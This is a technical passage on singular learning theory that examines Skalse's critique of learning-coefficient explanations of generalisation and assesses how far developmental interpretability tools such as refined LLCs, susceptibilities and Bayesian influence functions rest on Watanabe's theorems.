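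Skalse disputes the premise that low coefficients mean simple functions. He does not object to treating SGD as approximately Bayesian, because he considers gradient descent empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling. For him, the puzzle is why training usually finds a function that does well on new data. A large network can often fit random labels, so most of the functions that fit its training data would do badly on new data.

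He adds that this is only puzzling when data are scarce. Classical theory covers large datasets through the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is D, any learner that minimises training error needs at most about D/ε² examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the error of the best function in the class. For D = 1 million and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million examples. With fewer examples, the outcome depends on which functions the learner tends to find, and Skalse argues that Watanabe's theorem doesn't explain that tendency.

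### Skalse's polynomial

His counterexample is a model with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

In Skalse's example, the only training point is (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. He considers the constant function the simplest, but claims that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so the model would be biased towards the most complicated of the five.

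The claim about the learning coefficient is wrong. Suppose one of the five functions is the truth and the inputs are spread over an interval. The excess loss then behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each power of x. Each error involves separate weights, so their learning coefficients add. Each contributes 1/2, whether its product of weights must equal 0 or 1, so the total is 5/2 for each of the five functions.

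Only the multiplicity differs. It is 11 for x⁴, 10 for x³, 9 for x², 8 for x and 7 for the constant function. At a million examples, this lowers the free energy of x⁴ relative to the constant function by 4 log log n, or about 10.5, ignoring any difference in the terms that don't grow with n. Skalse is right about the direction of the preference, but it comes from the smaller log log n term.

If the loss includes only the one training point, all the solutions again have the same learning coefficient. Changing θ₁ always changes f(1) at the same rate, so the solutions form a smooth surface and the coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on it.

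Raising single weights to powers, instead of multiplying separate weights, repairs the example:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂³x³ + θ₃⁵x² + θ₄⁷x + θ₅⁹.

A term θ^p that must be zero contributes 1/(2p) to the learning coefficient, so the coefficient is about 0.89 if the true function is x⁴ and 1.34 if it is the constant 1. The more complicated function now has the lower coefficient.

Skalse had already made two corrections to his post in response to comments. His first version attached the products of weights to the powers of x in the opposite order and used (0, 0) as the training point. Murfet wrote that he was not sure which solution had the lower coefficient, but agreed that one could build a model with the property Skalse wanted.

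### A lookup table with a low coefficient

Lau and colleagues built such a model in response to Skalse. It has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The noise has variance 1, and the average squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 2. If the lookup table is the true function, the excess loss is w¹⁶ and the learning coefficient is 1/16. If the identity is the true function, the excess loss is (1 − w⁸)², which is quadratic near w = 1, so the coefficient is 1/2.

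At a tolerance of 0.0001, the parameters that reproduce the table fill 56% of the interval, while those for the identity fill 0.13%. Halving a small error requires half a bit for the identity but only a sixteenth of a bit for the table.

The generalisation theorem holds whether the true function is the lookup table or the identity, with a leading term of 1/(16n) for the table and 1/(2n) for the identity. The low coefficient therefore helps generalisation only if the data come from the lookup table.

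With little data, the preference for the table can worsen predictions substantially. Suppose the true function is the identity, but the table agrees with it on every training input. Every w then fits the data equally well, so under a uniform prior the average of w⁸ is 1/9. On a new input, the Bayesian prediction therefore gives the identity a weight of 1/9 and the table a weight of 8/9.

Lau and colleagues use this model to separate two kinds of complexity. Model complexity, which the LLC measures, is how complex a function is when expressed with a particular model's parameters. Model-independent complexity, such as Kolmogorov complexity, is a property of the task itself. They agree with Skalse that a bias towards low LLC cannot by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions, and that such an explanation would be circular.

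They also consider their example contrived. Its parameter only mixes two functions chosen in advance, whereas a network's weights define an internal algorithm and seem more like source code than tuning constants. They therefore think the LLC might be model-independent in some way for neural networks, but leave this to future work.

### What the replies defend

In his replies to Skalse, Murfet divides the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. One is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise at all, when by the classical penalty of (d/2) log n it should not. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, provided that the large-n formulas, relatively finite variance and the link between the posterior and SGD hold in practice.

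The other question is why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. Murfet says the theory does not yet answer this. It reduces the question to why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks on such data. Skalse accepts that this reduction is relevant and nontrivial, but thinks that studying the map from parameters to functions gets closer to an answer. He also agrees that Murfet's statement of the unresolved question is exactly the criticism he was making.

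Some expository posts had suggested a stronger conclusion. One, by Jesse Hoogland, put equivalence signs between complex singularities, fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation. Murfet defended the posts' technical content. But he had met people who believed the theory had solved the puzzle, and he called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputes Skalse's claim that the theory abstracts away from both the prior and the map from parameters to functions. He argues that the learning coefficient is defined in terms of the true distribution, the prior and this map, and that Skalse's polynomial relies on that dependence. Foré considers λ/n a satisfying answer for Bayesian learning, but grants that practitioners usually train a single parameter vector with SGD and often care about finite samples.

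Foré is right about the definition, but Skalse's objection still applies to the explanation, because the theorem holds for both good and bad maps. To explain why networks generalise well, one would have to calculate λ for networks on realistic data and show that it is low.

### From the coefficient to description length

Murfet relates λ to the information needed to refine a parameter that is already nearly right. Reducing the loss tolerance from 1/n to 1/(n + 1) shrinks the low-loss volume by a factor of about (1 + 1/n)^λ, so the refinement takes about λ/n nats, the same as the leading term of the Bayesian generalisation error. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, is the number of bits needed to specify the whole function from scratch.

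Ignoring the multiplicity, the number of bits needed to find the low-loss region is

−log₂ V(ε) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) − log₂ c,

where c is the constant in the volume law. The initial cost of reaching the right region can be in c, which the learning coefficient doesn't measure. At a coarse tolerance, c may matter more than λ. This is similar to the problem of remainder terms at small n.

One of the comments on Skalse's post sketches a general link between volume and description length. If random weights compute a function f with probability P(f), then f has a description of about −log₂ P(f) bits once the map from weights to functions is known. Therefore

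K(f) ≤ K(map) − log₂ P(f) + constant,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. If the map is simple, a function that occupies a large share of parameter space must be simple too. The model with the lookup table doesn't violate this bound, because describing its map requires describing the table.

The inequality does not imply that every simple function has a large share. According to the comment, polynomial models also satisfy it but can still generalise badly. Skalse's own explanation of generalisation is that the map is strongly biased towards simple functions and SGD samples from it roughly at random. That explanation therefore also needs to account for what makes neural networks better than other simple maps.

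Completing the argument from low coefficients would require showing, for a real architecture, that functions with short descriptions have parameters with low coefficients and that functions with long descriptions do not. The initial penalty in c would also have to be smaller for functions with shorter descriptions, or small enough to ignore.

Mathematicians have proved parts of the first result:

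- **Linear networks.** Aoyagi's formula generally gives lower coefficients to functions of lower rank.
- **ReLU networks.** For bounded inputs, Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound on the coefficient of log n is lower when a smaller network generated the data. With one input and one output, a generating network with 2 hidden units gives a bound of 3.5, and one with 20 gives 30.5.

Neither result rules out low coefficients for complicated functions, but the ReLU result supports an argument from the comments on Skalse's post. If a small network generates the data, a wider learner has surplus units whose weights can change without affecting the output, so its coefficient is low. Skalse asked whether this argument assumes that networks are biased towards the functions the world contains. The reply was that the argument assumes small networks describe the world's data well, an empirical claim that no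 theorem about λ can prove.

### Data from outside the training distribution

The generalisation theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x + w₂z + noise, the true function is y = x, and x and z are always equal during training. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the predictions, so the learning coefficient is 1/2 instead of the 1 it would be if x and z varied separately. The Bayesian error on new data from the training distribution is about 1/(2n).

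If both weights have a standard Gaussian prior, the average prediction approaches ½x + ½z as n grows. On new data where x and z are independent with variance 1, its mean squared error approaches 1/2, and more training data of the original kind will not reduce it. This error comes from the same ambiguity that lowers the learning coefficient.

The discussion *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* raises the same problem for networks. The theory treats all the parameters that keep posterior probability after training as one hypothesis, although some may behave completely differently on other data. The discussion suggests comparing the hidden representations these parameters produce on the training data, as well as their outputs. This would reveal the ambiguity in the two-input model, where w₁x and w₂z vary across the posterior even though their sum hardly changes.

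## Which theorems developmental interpretability relies on

The tools of developmental interpretability include the LLC estimate, versions of it restricted to part of a network or to one kind of data, and measurements of how a network responds to a slight change in its training data. Some of these tools depend on Watanabe's theorems, while others need only a short calculation that holds for almost any probability distribution.

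### From the posterior to the training path

All of these tools examine a network by averaging over parameters near a checkpoint. They treat each neighbourhood along the training path as one of the regions, or internal models, that a Bayesian learner selects among. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* credits Chen and colleagues and Lau and colleagues with this extension of the theory to SGD. It cites works including *You Are What You Eat* (2025), by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, for the broader claim that singular learning theory can serve as a framework for deep learning.

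Describing a checkpoint in this way assumes that the Gaussian pull marks out a meaningful neighbourhood, and that averages over it are informative about the network at its centre. It does not require SGD to sample from a posterior. Predicting the course of training requires the stronger assumption that SGD trades loss against the LLC roughly as the posterior does, with training steps in place of examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* treats Bayesian learning as an idealisation whose predictions must be tested on real training.

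Levine mentions that Khan and Rue derive SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. Their derivation does not show that SGD favours regions with low LLCs.

Curves of the LLC estimate over training rely on the local free energy formula and Watanabe's theorem about the average loss, whose hypotheses most checkpoints do not meet.

Even at a true minimum, no theorem establishes which mechanism a low LLC implies. Levine poses this as an open problem for a network that squares its hidden activations and learns addition modulo an odd number p. In some known exact solutions, each active hidden unit uses waves of a single frequency. Levine asks whether every exact solution with the smallest LLC in a ball around such a solution has this form. The first case worth checking is p = 5 with nine hidden units.

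### Refined learning coefficients

A single number for a whole network cannot show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the parameters into two groups, w = (u, v). It holds u at its trained value and varies only v, which might be the weights of one attention head. The weight-refined LLC is the exponent of the low-loss volume in the space of v. Measuring the loss on a different dataset gives the data-refined LLC, and the two refinements can be combined.

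If w* is a local minimum of the population loss, then v* is still a local minimum when u is fixed. But w* may not be a local minimum of the loss on different data. For example, if a network has one weight w, with loss ½(w − 1)² on half its data and ½(w + 1)² on the other half, training on all the data gives w = 0. This is not a local minimum of either half's loss, so the data-refined LLC is undefined there for both halves.

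The estimator still returns a number. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Structural Inference* that they follow Wang and colleagues in setting nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With exact sampling, these settings would give estimates of about 0.05 on the full data and −2.6 on either half.

These settings also make the pull very strong. By the closed form for quadratic losses, a direction of curvature 1 contributes only 0.045 to the estimate. If all curvatures are well below 10, the estimate is about a twentieth of the Hessian's trace. Wang and colleagues report that LLC estimates consistently outperformed the Hessian's trace and rank and the trace of the Fisher information matrix. Their advantage over the Hessian's trace suggests that some curvatures are not small compared with 10, or that the loss is not quadratic at the scale sampled.

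### What the refined estimates found

Wang and colleagues studied the small language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages. It has two layers with eight attention heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

To identify each head's function without using the LLC, they ablated the head by replacing its output with an average, then examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They found two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7), two heads that attend to the previous token and one that attends to the current token. The other eleven mainly predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps. Three of these specialise in closing brackets and similar pairs. Such patterns accounted for 98% of the affected predictions for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7.

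Automatic clustering of the heads' weight-refined LLC curves reproduced the main functional types. In layer 1, heads with higher estimates tended to have memorised more multigrams. Wang and colleagues say they needed the whole curves because the values at the end of training would not have been enough to cluster the heads confidently.

The data-refined estimates allowed a stricter test. Because computer code often repeats itself, Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on the training data, and heads specialised in multigrams that are rare in code to have lower ones. The measurements matched these expectations. The two induction heads had almost equal estimates on the training data, but head 1:6 had a clearly higher estimate on code, suggesting that it specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, since the predictions most dependent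 on 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. The estimates suggested that multigram heads in layer 0 were losing information about these patterns late in training. To test whether these heads had begun to support heads in layer 1, they disrupted only the signals passing from the layer 0 multigram heads to head 1:5. By the end of training, the disruption clearly worsened predictions of nested closing brackets but had little effect on unnested ones.

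### The identity behind susceptibilities

To derive how a local average responds to a change in the data, suppose that data from another source, such as legal text, replace a fraction h of the training data. If L′ is the loss on the new source, the mixture has loss

L^h(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w), with ΔL = L′ − L.

Let A(w) be the quantity to be averaged, which researchers call the observable, and let φ(w) be the prior, here the Gaussian pull. The average is a ratio of two integrals:

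E_h[A] = ∫ A exp(−nβL^h) φ dw / ∫ exp(−nβL^h) φ dw.

Differentiating either integral with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ ΔL. At h = 0, the quotient rule then gives

dE_h[A]/dh = −nβ (E[A ΔL] − E[A] E[ΔL]) = −nβ Cov(A, ΔL).

Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as this derivative divided by nβ, so χ = −Cov(A, ΔL).

For example, let the original loss be ½w², the new loss ½(w − 1)², and the prior flat. The mixture's posterior is centred at w = h, so its mean moves at rate 1 as h changes. The identity gives the same rate. The variance of w is 1/(nβ) and ΔL is −w plus a constant, so −nβ Cov(w, ΔL) = 1 for any positive nβ.

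The calculation requires the integrals to be finite and differentiable in h, but it does not require a large n, an analytic loss, relatively finite variance or a local minimum. Baker and colleagues state the identity for the population loss and use training data to estimate it, but the same derivation works for the training loss.

The covariance formula requires the observable to stay fixed as the data shift. In the percolation experiments described earlier, the observable is the loss on the shifted data, so the full derivative has an additional term. The covariance gives only the response with the observable's data held fixed.

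Since the identity is exact, most of the uncertainty comes from the sampler. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their main limitation and say that the effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood. For single tokens, they used four chains of 100 draws each. With 400 independent draws, the typical error would be about 5% of the product of the two standard deviations. Draws from the same chain are correlated, so the actual error is probably larger.

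### What a head's susceptibility contains

To study one attention head, Baker and colleagues measure how much the loss rises when that head's weights move and all other weights stay at their trained values. Their observable contains a delta function that fixes the other weights at those values. Its average over the full distribution is therefore the probability density of the other weights at their trained values, multiplied by the average rise in loss when only the head's weights move.

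New data can change both P and R. If E_head denotes an average with only the head moving and E_all an average with every weight moving, dividing the susceptibility by P gives

−Cov_head(loss rise, ΔL) + R (E_all[ΔL] − E_head[ΔL]).

The estimator computes this expression from separate samples for the head and the whole network. The covariance term is the response of R itself, and the other term comes from the change in P.

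The term from P can be much larger than the covariance term. Suppose that a head has 1,000 weights, the network has 10,000, the average loss has equal curvature in every direction, and one token's loss has slightly more curvature in each. For that token, the term from P is 4,500 times as large as the covariance term. The term from P mainly measures how much the token's loss rises when all the network's weights move, which is the same for every head apart from a scaling factor.

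Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and calculated a susceptibility for every token and head. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns across heads that accounted for most of the variation. The first pattern was nearly uniform across heads and accounted for 95.3% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 1. They interpret it as word segmentation, because susceptibilities tended to be positive at word endings and negative at word starts. A shared sensitivity to movement in all the weights could also produce this uniformity.

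The second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1, but it is better evidence that the method locates structure because it separates exactly the five heads of the known induction circuit from the other eleven. If the signs within each layer were random, the chance of this split would be roughly 1 in 16,000. The induction circuit also appeared in the second component in all four independently trained networks.

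*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the approach to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. It maps 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities and reports clusters for hundreds of patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Baker and colleagues put the cost of analysing one checkpoint at about $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

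In the study of physical data, a transformer with 433,000 parameters learned to predict the motion of 64 colliding particles. The researchers measured its susceptibility, or response, to a shift towards states with larger collision forces. At first, the shift raised the expected loss as measured through the attention heads. This response changed sign as the model's error on colliding particles fell sharply, while the susceptibility for the whole network stayed flat.

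### Bayesian influence functions

Influence functions estimate how much one training example affects a prediction. The Bayesian version follows from the same identity. If one adds h times the loss on a training example to the exponent and uses the loss on a test example as the observable, the derivative is

−Cov(ℓ_test, ℓ_train).

A negative value means that giving the training example more weight lowers the expected loss on the test example. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* cites three 2025 studies by Kreer, Lee, Adam and their colleagues that use the version localised around a checkpoint.

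The classical influence function multiplies the two examples' gradients by the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist at a degenerate minimum. If the local distribution is narrow enough for both losses to be nearly linear and the average loss to be quadratic, the covariance becomes

∇ℓ_test · (nβH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_train,

where H is the Hessian and I is the identity matrix. The pull keeps the inverse finite. Practitioners often do the same by adding a small constant to the Hessian's eigenvalues. When γ is much larger than nβ times every curvature, the expression is just the dot product of the gradients divided by γ. Under a very strong pull, the sampler therefore adds little to a much cheaper calculation.

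### Compression and description length

Compression studies test whether the LLC predicts how far one can simplify a network's weights before its loss rises too much. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals and colleagues, 2025) links the LLC to minimum description length. Baker and colleagues cite this paper for LLC estimates on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The theoretical basis of developmental interpretability is the volume law, with the local learning coefficient (LLC) interpreted as a number of bits. This interpretation describes an efficient code that uses no bits for flat directions.

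Quantisation, which rounds every weight to a grid, is not such a code. With grid spacing s, each rounding error has a variance of about s²/12, so a quadratic loss rises by about s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. A minimum with 1,000 curved directions has an LLC of 500 whether the curvatures are all 1 or all 0.01. But the flatter minimum allows a grid ten times as coarse for the same rise in loss, which saves 3.3 bits per weight. Since LLC estimates also depend on curvature, they could correlate with compressibility even among networks with equal LLCs.

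Pruning sets weights to zero, which can move the parameters well outside the neighbourhood that the LLC describes. In the model y = abx with true function y = x, every solution has a flat direction and an LLC of ½, but setting either weight to zero makes the output zero for every input.

### The tools and their theorems

| Tool | Theorem behind it | Do the hypotheses hold in use? | What remains if they fail |
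| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLC curves over training | Local free energy formula and average-loss theorem | Usually not, because most checkpoints are not local minima | The average rise in loss at stated settings |
| Weight-refined LLC | The same theorems, for the chosen weights | A local minimum stays one, but the network may not be at one | A measure of how sensitive the loss is to part of the network |
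| Data-refined LLC | The same theorems, for the new data | Usually not, because training minimised a different loss | A comparison between datasets, which can give negative estimates |
| Susceptibilities | Covariance identity, at any n and β | Yes, for a well-defined local distribution, but sampling is approximate | Correlations among the parameters the sampler visits |
| Bayesian influence functions | The same identity, for one example's weight | As for susceptibilities | An approximate score for how examples affect each other |
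| Compression studies | Volume law | Only for small tolerances and efficient codes | An empirical correlation that curvature may explain |
| Predictions of training stages | Free energy comparison between regions | No theorem extends the comparison to SGD | A hypothesis for experiments to test |

### How much work the theory does

The best argument for these tools is that some of their predictions came true. Refined LLC estimates suggested that head 1:6 specialised in code, and ablation later supported this. Susceptibilities identified better training data for the percolation task, and retraining later confirmed that the data was better. Levine adds that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters.

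One can accept these results and still doubt that singular learning theory explains them, because the covariance identity also holds for regular models and uses neither Hironaka's theorem nor the LLC. Baker and colleagues describe a head's susceptibility as "a kind of 'rate of change'" of its LLC. That interpretation is valid only under the conditions in which the average loss measures an LLC, but the covariance is meaningful without them.

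Comparisons with ablation don't resolve the disagreement. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibilities for single tokens and the change in loss after ablation, and concluded that susceptibilities carry additional information. Noise would also produce a low correlation, although it could not easily explain why the induction circuit appeared in all four networks.

The percolation study compared susceptibilities with three simpler measures. The loss did not identify the data that helped most, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to identify it. The dot product between the gradient on each kind of data and the gradient at the cells needed for a path ranked the data consistently, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning the task. Susceptibilities, which are estimated by sampling, therefore gave a cleaner signal in this study. This supports averaging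 over a neighbourhood, but it is not evidence that degeneracy produced the signal.

Repeating the clustering of attention heads at several values of γ would test the role of degeneracy more directly. If the heads still separate by type when γ is so large that their estimates reflect only the trace of the Hessian, ordinary curvature is enough to explain the result. If they separate only when γ is smaller, nβ is larger and the chains have converged, the result must depend on aspects of the low-loss region's shape that the trace doesn't capture.
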